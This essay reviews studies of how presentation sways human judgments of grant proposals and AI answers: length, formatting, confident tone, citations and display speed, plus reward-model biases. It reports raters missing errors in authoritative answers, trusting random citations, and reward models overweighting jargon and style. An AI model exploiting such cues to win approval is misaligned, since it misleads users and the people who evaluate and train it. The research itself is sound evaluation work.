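If presentation strongly affects grant decisions, reviewers who can't see the full proposal should reach different conclusions from those who can. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) tested this in the first round of a Dutch Research Council competition for early-career awards of €800,000. The competition had 58 regular panellists and 182 applications in the social sciences and humanities. The council also recruited 41 "shadow" panellists whose scores didn't affect funding. Twenty of them saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other 21 saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary.

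Simsek and colleagues took pairs of applications and checked whether a shadow panellist and a regular panellist ranked them in the same order. Shadow panellists with the full text agreed with the regular panellists 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for those without it. This difference of 3.7 points was not significant (p = 0.43). Random scoring would produce 50% agreement. When the researchers compared scores instead of rankings, the shadow panellists without the full text were slightly closer to the regular ones.

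The experiment could have missed a substantial effect. The estimated difference was about four points, with a p-value of 0.43, which implies a standard error of about 4.7 points. The difference would have had to exceed about 9 points to be significant. Shadow panellists with the full text were only 8.9 points above chance, so even if those without it had ranked applications at random, the difference would probably have fallen just short of significance. Simsek and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical power was limited and describe their estimate as small.

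They also use a simple model to show when the full text should increase agreement. Suppose a panellist who reads the proposal gives a score of $C + T + E_P$, where $C$ is the quality of the CV, $T$ is the quality of the proposal and $E_P$ is random error. A panellist without the proposal uses the CV to guess its quality and gives a score of $2C + E_N$. Two panellists will then agree more when both have read the proposal if

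$$2\,[\mathrm{Var}(C) - \mathrm{Cov}(C,T)] > \mathrm{Var}(E_P) - \mathrm{Var}(E_N)$$

The left side is large when proposals reveal something that CVs don't, and the right side is large when judging proposals adds a lot of error. Reading the full text might therefore make little difference either because strong CVs and strong proposals go together or because panellists can't agree on what a strong proposal is. The results favour the second explanation. When two panellists read the proposals and scored them separately from the CVs, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53.4% of the time.

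That low agreement is some evidence that the panellists didn't share a strong preference for a particular style. If most of them had favoured the more polished proposals, their rankings should have matched more often. They could still have had strong but conflicting tastes, with one rewarding technical language and another marking it down. Van den Besselaar and Mom found that style predicted success in the first round of European grants, but that may partly be because applicants who wrote in the successful style also had better CVs, or reviewers there may have had more similar tastes.

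The Dutch result also comes from a competition in which the CV counted for 40% of the score, as much as the proposal. Crowdfunding backers and people who rate anonymous ideas often know much less about the writer. Panellists who didn't see the full proposal still read a summary, and its wording could have influenced them.

### Cues about who had the idea

Readers may also judge an idea by its contributor's reputation. Ye and Koh (2025), in *Idea Evaluation Bias and Debiasing in Crowdsourcing Contests*, studied contests in which companies ask the public to solve a problem. The companies often lack the expertise to judge the answers, so they have a reason to rely on signs of the contributor's ability. Ye and Koh found that a contributor's ideas received better evaluations immediately after the contest site upgraded the contributor's status.

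A person's ability is unlikely to jump on the day of an upgrade, so the comparison suggests the new status made a difference. But the upgrade might also have encouraged contributors to put more effort into their next ideas, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Ye and Koh then ran an online experiment on ways to reduce the bias. Signs of ability had less influence when the researchers made them less diagnostic (less useful for telling good ideas from bad ones). Grouping ideas by length makes length less diagnostic, since it can't help a rater choose between ideas that are about equally long. Arena voters can't see the models' names, the most obvious sign of ability, but they can still see when one answer is longer or more neatly formatted.

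## Votes on AI answers in public arenas and preference datasets

Arena voters choose between answers that differ in length and layout as well as content. Nobody edits the answers to match in length and layout, so a longer answer may win because it is longer or because it is better. Records of funded grants have the same weakness. In arena data, though, both answers in a pair respond to the same question, and the same models appear in thousands of pairs, so researchers can check whether a model wins more often when it happens to write more.

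### Adding style to the ranking formula

LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). It wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected.

The method starts by measuring each answer. LMSYS counted its tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold phrases and lists. For each of these features, it then took the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

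$$\frac{x_A - x_B}{x_A + x_B}$$

Answers of 20 and 40 tokens are therefore much further apart than answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS converted these differences to standard deviations, called $d_1$ to $d_4$ here, and added them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 d_1 + \gamma_2 d_2 + \gamma_3 d_3 + \gamma_4 d_4)\right)}$$

Fitting the formula now gives style coefficients $\gamma$ as well as model scores $s$. Each $\gamma$ measures how strongly one feature is associated with winning, and sorting the models by $s$ gives the adjusted ranking. When two answers match on every feature, the extra terms are zero, so the adjusted scores estimate how often A would beat B if their answers had the same length and formatting.

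Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.405, or 70 points on the usual arena scale. Suppose also that A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's, and that the length coefficient is 0.249, LMSYS's estimate. Length then accounts for 0.249 of the difference, leaving 0.156, or 27 points. A should win only about 54% of votes between answers of equal length.

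Because every model has its own score, the length coefficient reflects whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's, rather than whether better models tend to write more. But its answers may also be more complete in those cases. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps could make an answer both longer and better.

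In the 2024 data, length mattered far more than formatting. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 28% higher odds of winning, compared with 3% for lists and about 2% each for headers and bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the figure for lists rose to 12%, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

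### Waiting time, tone and position

Voters in other arenas have since shown similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a site that interrupts people's ordinary chats to ask them to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th in the ranking. Controlling for formatting moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th.

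Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more thought, but notes that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. A model that spends longer reasoning about a question may answer it better. In that case, controlling for loading time would penalise the model for reasoning that improved its answers.

Tone is even harder to separate from what the user wanted. In April 2025, Arena (then also called LMArena) had a language model classify the tone of answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. These win rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer, so they may partly reflect better models writing more cheerful answers.

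An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell when Arena controlled for tone and emoji as well as formatting. According to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customised that version to optimise for human preference.

Adjusting for position is easier to justify than adjusting for length. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site added a term for position, because voters in a new type of comparison favoured the answer on the left. An answer's position doesn't affect its quality, so this term removes only error. A length term may also remove some quality, since extra length can make an answer better.

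Style coefficients can also differ between settings. In ordinary chat, they stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. But in August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry formula for its leaderboard of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

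Zilinskas and colleagues extended style control to the language of the answers. They used 137,293 French votes from compar:IA in which the voter picked a winner, and measured only the text on the screen at the time of the vote. The table shows how the odds of winning changed for each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature. The last column uses about 127,000 of the votes.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
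|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The figure for bold text falls from 27% to 11% as the formula includes more features, because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be longer and to have headers and lists. Features that usually occur together share the credit, so the figure for each depends on which others are in the formula. None of the three columns gives the effect of bolding a few words in an otherwise unchanged answer.

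Bold text matters more than length in this study, whereas LMSYS found the reverse, perhaps partly because the two studies scaled the features differently. The 8.3% figure also understates the importance of length, because the formula includes the number of different words divided by the total number of words. That ratio falls as a text gets longer, so it accounts for some of the association between length and winning. When Zilinskas and colleagues separated the votes by answer length, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

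They measured vocabulary variety by counting the different words in every run of 50 words and averaging the results, which avoids penalising long answers. A run with 40 different words scores 0.8. Under several alternative measures, more variety also went with higher odds of winning, by between 11.7% and 13.3%. Voters can't see variety at a glance the way they can see bold text. Variety may also partly reflect content, since an answer that makes more separate points usually needs more different words.

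Much of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. The models that voters prefer tend to use more bold text and more varied words, but they may win for other reasons. Without a score for each model, the figure would be 29.1% instead of 11.0% for bold text, and 32.3% instead of 16.8% for vocabulary variety.

Bold text also matters less in longer conversations. In the formatting-only analysis, it was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7.4% when they had asked at least two. When the analysis also included length and language, those figures were 15.8% and 3.1%, while the figure for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues may carry less weight once voters have seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This would fit the theories in which people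 rely on simple cues when they have little other information.

The comparison isn't a fair test of that idea, because people choose whether to continue a conversation. The way the study counts bold text may also contribute. It adds up the bold phrases in all of a model's answers, so ten extra phrases might be in one answer or spread over several. Phrases that are spread out are less conspicuous, and voters could respond to them less without reading any more carefully. However, length also accumulates over a conversation, and its association with winning fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%.

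The association with bold text was positive in all 14 subjects that Zilinskas and colleagues examined, from 15% in education to 64% in politics, though estimates for the smaller groups were imprecise. By task, it was strongest for requests for advice (39%). For translations, it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero, which is reassuring because a translation rarely needs bold text that the original didn't have.

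### Whether the adjusted ranking is better

Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies style control by default, showed similarly large shifts in July 2026. The adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Small changes in scores can cause such jumps because many models have similar scores. In the formatting-only analysis, adjusting the scores changed which model was the favourite in only 5.3% of votes. Presentation also adds little to predictions of individual votes. With formatting alone, the formula correctly predicted the winner 63.5% of the time, and adding all the length and language measures raised this to 64.2%.

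The adjusted ranking will seem more believable to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to lead, but Zilinskas and colleagues wanted better evidence. They compared both rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and FrontierMath. If formatting misleads voters and style control corrects the error, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely with the benchmarks.

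Adjusting the ranking did not make it agree better with the benchmarks. The broadest comparison covered 38 models and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with each of the seven benchmarks.

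The seven results in the same direction are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the comparisons share the same votes and many of the same models. None of the seven differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. For the Epoch index, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.05. The test also couldn't include the largest changes, because the index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

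More capable models may format their answers more, in which case style control removes some of the evidence of their ability. The average amount of formatting in a model's answers correlates with its raw rating (0.60), but that rating comes from the same votes, so the correlation might only show that voters like formatting. Benchmarks are also an incomplete measure of quality, because a test that checks only whether the final answer is correct doesn't measure how easy the response is to follow.

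Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. The raw ranking predicts which model's answers people will prefer as written, which may be what someone choosing a chatbot wants to know. The adjusted ranking estimates which they would prefer if the answers matched on the measured features. The gap between the two shows how much a model's position depends on those features, but not how much of that dependence is contamination.

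### Finding preferences nobody thought to measure

Style control can adjust only for features someone has chosen in advance. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds features in the data, then tests whether they predict votes.

Movva and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair. To find out what each feature meant, they showed a language model five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the answers. They kept a description only if it also fitted pairs that hadn't been used to write it.

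Finally, they tested which features predicted the preferred answer, holding the difference in word count constant. They used seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point changes in an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (arena votes) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
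| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment (paid annotators) | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (paid annotators) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit (user votes) | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

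The 19 points for formatting on LMArena are a much larger difference than the 19% for bold text on compar:IA. Odds that are 19% higher move an even match from 50% to about 54%, whereas 19 points could mean a move from 40% to 59%. The LMArena figure is larger partly because it combines several kinds of formatting, and partly because Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for which model wrote the answer. On compar:IA, leaving out the models' scores nearly tripled the figure for bold text.

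Community Alignment avoids that problem because a single model wrote all the answers to each question. The preference for optimism therefore can't be explained by better models being more optimistic. But an answer that leaves out criticism also contains different information, and a person who wanted encouragement may have had good reason to choose it. The result for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is just as ambiguous, because an answer that says "I'm not sure" may give the same advice in a more cautious tone, while one that deflects the question gives no advice.

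The sustainability result shows that a feature's name can be misleading. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so the annotators were probably marking answers down for going off topic. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

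Structured formatting and direct, relevant answers were popular across the datasets, but many other preferences varied. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was strongly popular on LMArena, while PRISM annotators, whom the organisers had encouraged to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked it more than anything else tested across the datasets. A preference found in one dataset therefore may not hold in another. These differences aren't in themselves evidence of bias, because people can sensibly want one tone when they ask for a joke and another when they ask about abortion.

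Individual raters also disagree about formatting. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points reduced an answer's win rate by 48 points, the largest drop of any feature. But annotators also differed most on this preference, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. If tastes differ that much, no single correction for formatting can be right for all raters.

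The 32 features capture only part of what raters respond to. On average, they improved on chance at predicting preferences by about two thirds as much as a reward model did. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that annotators had written. In 60% of cases, at least one feature present in the pair matched the annotator's reason, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the absent ones. So the method often identifies something raters were aware of, but a language model did the matching, and some of its matches were evidently loose.

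The method can also identify individual votes that a developer may not want to learn from. On LMArena, the strongest preference was against refusals, and many of those votes favoured an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test for reward models rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions didn't measurably change.

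This success doesn't show that reversing votes would also work for style, because whether to refuse is a matter of substance. Movva and colleagues could reverse these votes because they had a view of which answer was better that didn't depend on the votes. With bold text, nobody knows which votes to reverse, because a vote for the formatted answer can be sensible.

### Doctors and trained annotators

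*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared answers from 12 models. Bold text and lists predicted which answer won even among these experts, so an inability to judge the content may not fully explain why formatting wins votes. The preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length had almost no association with winning once the analysis accounted for formatting and model scores.

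Wu and colleagues conclude that length contributes little to how clinicians judge quality, but they had too few votes to rule out a modest effect. They also describe the MedArena ranking as stable, because the scores with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96. The adjustment still moved the top model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to third. On compar:IA, the corresponding correlation for formatting was higher, at 0.985, and some models still moved by more than 20 places.

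Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The rest included clear presentation and references. A clinician who wants detail will tend to choose longer answers without caring about length itself. But clinicians who explained a vote may have read the answers more carefully, so their reasons may not represent the other 90% of votes.

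Length hardly mattered in a study with trained annotators and very short texts. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could play a character in situations such as an awkward meeting between former colleagues. At least three annotators judged each pair of replies, following detailed criteria. They had to give reasons that cited the content and couldn't simply write that one reply was "more thorough". The winning reply was longer in only 51% of comparisons.

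Wang and colleagues credit this to the short replies, the detailed criteria and the required reasons. All three were present throughout, so the study can't show which of them mattered. The instructions asked for replies of one to three sentences, so the replies may have differed little in length. The 51% also isn't adjusted for which model wrote each reply. If the more skilful models wrote shorter replies, that figure could conceal a preference for length.

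The study didn't test the influence of formatting, tone or confidence, on the grounds that the task doesn't involve them. That is reasonable for formatting but less convincing for tone, which is a large part of how a character comes across in conversation.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a useful test of whether voters look beyond appearances, because anyone can check a citation against the claim it is supposed to support. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that can search the web. An answer's odds of winning were about 23% higher for each standard deviation increase in citations. For each standard deviation increase in length, the odds were about 40% higher overall, but only 17% higher on questions that asked for a simple fact.

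Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, divided the answers into individual claims, and had a language model compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim were associated with about 33% higher odds of winning the vote, and citations to irrelevant pages with about 31% higher odds. Citations that contradicted the claim had no detectable association with winning.

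The simplest explanation is that voters see the citations but don't open them. An irrelevant citation makes an answer look better supported than it is, so votes won that way would contaminate the data. Bold text can arguably help the reader, but it is hard to argue that an irrelevant citation does.

The nearly equal figures are weaker evidence than they look, though. Longer answers make more claims and tend to have more citations of every kind, so the same pattern could appear if voters were responding to length or detail. The "irrelevant" group also includes pages on a related subject and claims that go slightly beyond their source, and some readers might find those links useful. With only 800 conversations, the study could also have missed a real penalty for contradictions.

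The votes weren't random. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the voters had asked the questions themselves. We can't tell how much from the experts' choices, because the experts saw the same citations and formatting as the voters.

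## Experiments that change the style of an AI answer and keep its content

Arena votes reflect both style and substance. To separate their effects, researchers have to vary the style themselves, and some have preserved the substance better than others.

### Confident answers and the errors raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. The models wrote some answers with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, sound cautious, use long technical words or use simple ones, and others with no such instruction. One group of paid raters marked errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Other groups scored the answers for overall quality or for assertiveness and complexity. Hosking and colleagues then checked about 60 answers of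 each kind themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most of the errors in every type of answer except the cautious ones. They reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, even though these contained about twice as many errors as the cautious answers. The complexity of an answer had no clear effect on how many errors they reported.

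The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When one model was told to sound cautious about making sloe gin, it wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, which is why the second column matters. But so few answers were checked that 12.5% and 24.6% are only about 6 and 14 answers, and the difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that raters found fewer errors in authoritative answers, although nothing suggests those answers were more accurate.

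Raters may have let one impression of an answer affect all their judgments of it. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question, raters correctly marked them as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual. An authoritative tone could similarly make the whole answer seem good. Answers that one group rated as more assertive tended to get higher quality scores from another group (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well, but the models differ in too many ways for this to show whether RLHF was the cause.

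### Longer explanations of the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation. In their main test of style, 179 people saw a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. Each answer came with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. This statement was part of a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence that gave no reasons.

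Confident wording raised people's estimates, as the earlier experiment would suggest, and so did length. Long explanations were more convincing than short ones (the data were 25 times more probable if this was true than if it wasn't), and the evidence that short explanations were more convincing than none was even stronger.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the extra confidence was not justified. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

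Steyvers and colleagues also report that people overestimated the models' accuracy. That finding is weaker, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions. The comparison of long and short explanations avoids this problem, since both came with the same questions.

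It was reasonable for people to take "I am not sure" into account. The phrase misled them only because the researchers assigned it regardless of how sure the model was. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. This was a reanalysis of existing responses rather than a new experiment, but it suggests that tone can be useful evidence if developers tie it to accuracy. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace the AI answers they doubted.

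In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warm and personalised AI answers, neither length nor readability predicted how persuasive the answers were. Personalising an answer added 21 words on average, which may be too few to matter, and it also changed more than the length. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief rather than preference, and someone might trust a long explanation more but still vote for the short one.

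### Advice with and without reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested a similar effect on decisions about proposals. The researchers took 48 entries from the 2024 health competition run by MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises through annual competitions. They recruited 72 people connected with the programme and 156 students and recent graduates to pass or fail the entries. Screeners had the full application and a two-and-a-half-minute countdown timer. Depending on the condition, they saw no advice, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

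When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, such as whether a prototype existed, adding the rationale made no significant difference. Screeners became 22.9 percentage points more likely to fail the entry with the recommendation alone and 19.6 points more likely with the rationale. When the criterion was a matter of judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, the increases were 20.3 points with the recommendation alone and 31.8 points with the rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

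When outside judges rated the entries, the screeners who had seen only the recommendation, without the rationale, did best. The rationale contained arguments as well as presentation, and if those arguments were good, reading them should have helped screeners choose better entries. The analysis gives no sign that the extra persuasion improved decisions, but it is a weak test of outcomes because it was supplementary, covered 48 entries, and relied on judges who were also people reading proposals. MIT Solve, which was using a screening tool by 2025, warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

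### Citations chosen at random

In Search Arena's votes, irrelevant citations correlated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones, but longer answers tended to have more of both. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, separated citations from length by adding them after the model had written its answer. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions, read answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with either no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations found by searching the web for the answer's content, and others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions.

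Participants trusted answers more when they included citations, even if the links were random, though they trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones. Five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and those who checked tended to report less trust.

Ding and colleagues treated about 3,000 ratings as independent when they compared zero, one and five links, but each person gave about ten, so the result is less certain than it would be with 3,000 independent ratings. Answers with links also took slightly longer to appear, which could have affected the ratings.

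### The same words, shown at once

The cleanest experiment so far changed how quickly answers appeared without changing their wording. In March 2026, compar:IA began reusing answers to save money. When a model had recently answered the same opening question, the site chose at random whether to show the visitor a new answer or a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, typically taking 4.3 seconds, while stored ones appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds.

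In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared votes on 265 texts that had been shown both gradually and all at once. The texts won 57% of their votes when shown gradually and 29% when shown all at once. In the comparison based on the random draw, which covered 1,005 votes, instant display cut an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. Compar:IA's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage.

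Voters justified these choices by criticizing the content. When the identical text appeared all at once, they were 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 23 points less likely to call it complete. The speed of display can't make a statement false, though some people may find gradually appearing text easier to follow, and a developer could reasonably count that as part of a good service. The result is also a reason to distrust raters' explanations of their votes, such as the clinicians' comments about depth and accuracy on MedArena.

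Ten questions accounted for 62% of the answers in the random comparison, and many questions were as simple as asking for the capital of France. The penalty looked larger for longer answers, but that trend wasn't statistically clear. Chen and colleagues found no detectable gain in votes when heavy traffic slowed an answer that was already appearing gradually, so waiting didn't explain the preference either. The slow answers that won on Scale AI's site may have won because the models had reasoned for longer.

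### Five features, one at a time

Most questions about style concern the text itself, so researchers have to rewrite answers to study them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o answer a question, then rewrite the answer to add one feature, such as length. A rater comparing that rewrite with the original might react to some other change that GPT-4o makes whenever it edits. So they had GPT-4o rewrite the long version again to make it shorter, and compared the two rewrites. Any change that GPT-4o makes in every rewrite should then appear in both.

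The researchers prepared 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements of each pair. The table gives the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature won, excluding ties and three-way splits. The reward models are four open models trained on the same data.

| Feature | Majority of raters | Reward models | Pairs on which all three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
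| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 42% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly lower | 22% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 16% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Vagueness | about 15% | about 61% | 57% |

The 15% for vagueness is an estimate based on the average gaps between raters and reward models. The last column follows from the published agreement scores, in which a unanimous pair counts as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds.

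With the content held roughly constant, people usually chose the shorter answer. Longer answers tend to win in arenas, which suggests that voters there are often rewarding the extra content. Padding slightly raised the creativity ratings of product ideas, but someone who asks a question has to read through it to get the answer. The result for lists, unlike the one for length, matches the pattern in arenas. Answers with bold text and lists tend to win on compar:IA and other arenas, and this experiment supports the view that layout itself wins votes.

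Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each feature and people's choices, where +1 would mean always choosing the version with more of the feature and −1 always choosing the version with less. The average was −0.12 for raters and +0.36 for a reward model. The raters' average is close to zero because it combines strong preferences in opposite directions. Choosing the structured version in 90% of pairs corresponds to about +0.8, and choosing jargon in 21% to about −0.6. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the features nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but this comparison ignores the difference in sign.

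Some of the human figures are less reliable than others. All three raters agreed about length less than 25% of the time, which is the rate expected from three coin tosses, though the option to choose a tie also made unanimity rarer. Their majority verdict on any single pair is therefore close to noise, but the overall lean towards shorter answers is clearer. The flattery test used invented questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The raters hadn't asked these questions and may not have shared the opinions, so an arena voter who receives the compliment directly may respond differently. Three AI models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

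Rewriting twice can't remove every unwanted change. GPT-4o may handle lengthening and shortening differently, for example by writing clumsy padding but good summaries, and raters would then be rewarding better prose. Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds, as Belem and colleagues found with other models. The vagueness rewrites had to change the content, because GPT-4o replaced specific claims with general ones. Three of the researchers judged those pairs, knowing what the experiment was about. The appendix prints the flattery prompt where the second structure prompt should be. If that isn't a copying error, GPT-4o was never told to take the lists back out.

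The experiments that varied length, structure and jargon used single-sentence questions in English. Raters who want a quick answer to such a question may have good reason to dislike jargon and extra length, but a specialist with a long technical problem might not.

### How a reward model exaggerates a slight preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a dataset used to train all four models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These figures may not reflect human preferences alone, because Skywork combines several datasets, including one that its creators built to correct biases in AI evaluators.

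A reward model can turn a small lean like the one for jargon into a consistent one. In the Bradley–Terry model, winning 54.4% of the time corresponds to a score advantage of

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.544}{0.456}\right) \approx 0.18$$

Raters with that preference for jargon would still choose the plain answer in 46 of 100 otherwise equal pairs. A reward model, however, gives the same answer the same score every time. If it adds 0.18 points for jargon, the answer with jargon scores higher in all 100 of these pairs. A count of wins would therefore exaggerate the model's preference for jargon, even if the model had learned the raters' preference exactly. The size of the score difference is as important as the number of wins.

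The reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature. Suppose that answers with jargon often come from models that know more about the subject, and that raters reward the knowledge. The reward model is trained only on the texts and the raters' choices, and technical words are easier to detect than expertise, so it may learn to reward the jargon instead. When an experiment adds jargon without adding knowledge, raters have nothing extra to reward, but the reward model still adds points for the jargon. This could explain why raters chose jargon in only 21% of the controlled pairs and reward models in 47.5%. On average the reward models didn't favour jargon, but they failed to learn how much people dislike it when it adds nothing.

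*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found a similar result for a much smaller change of wording, the construction "X rather than Y". Human raters in preference datasets modestly favoured answers that contained it. All four reward models in the study scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it, and the increase was largest for clauses that annoyed at least one of the study's readers.

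### Training the preference back out

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with new training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept that answer labeled as the loser. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, including some ordinary pairs for balance, which taught the models to associate the feature with losing answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

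| Feature | How often the reward models preferred it | How often they disagreed with raters |
|---|---|---|
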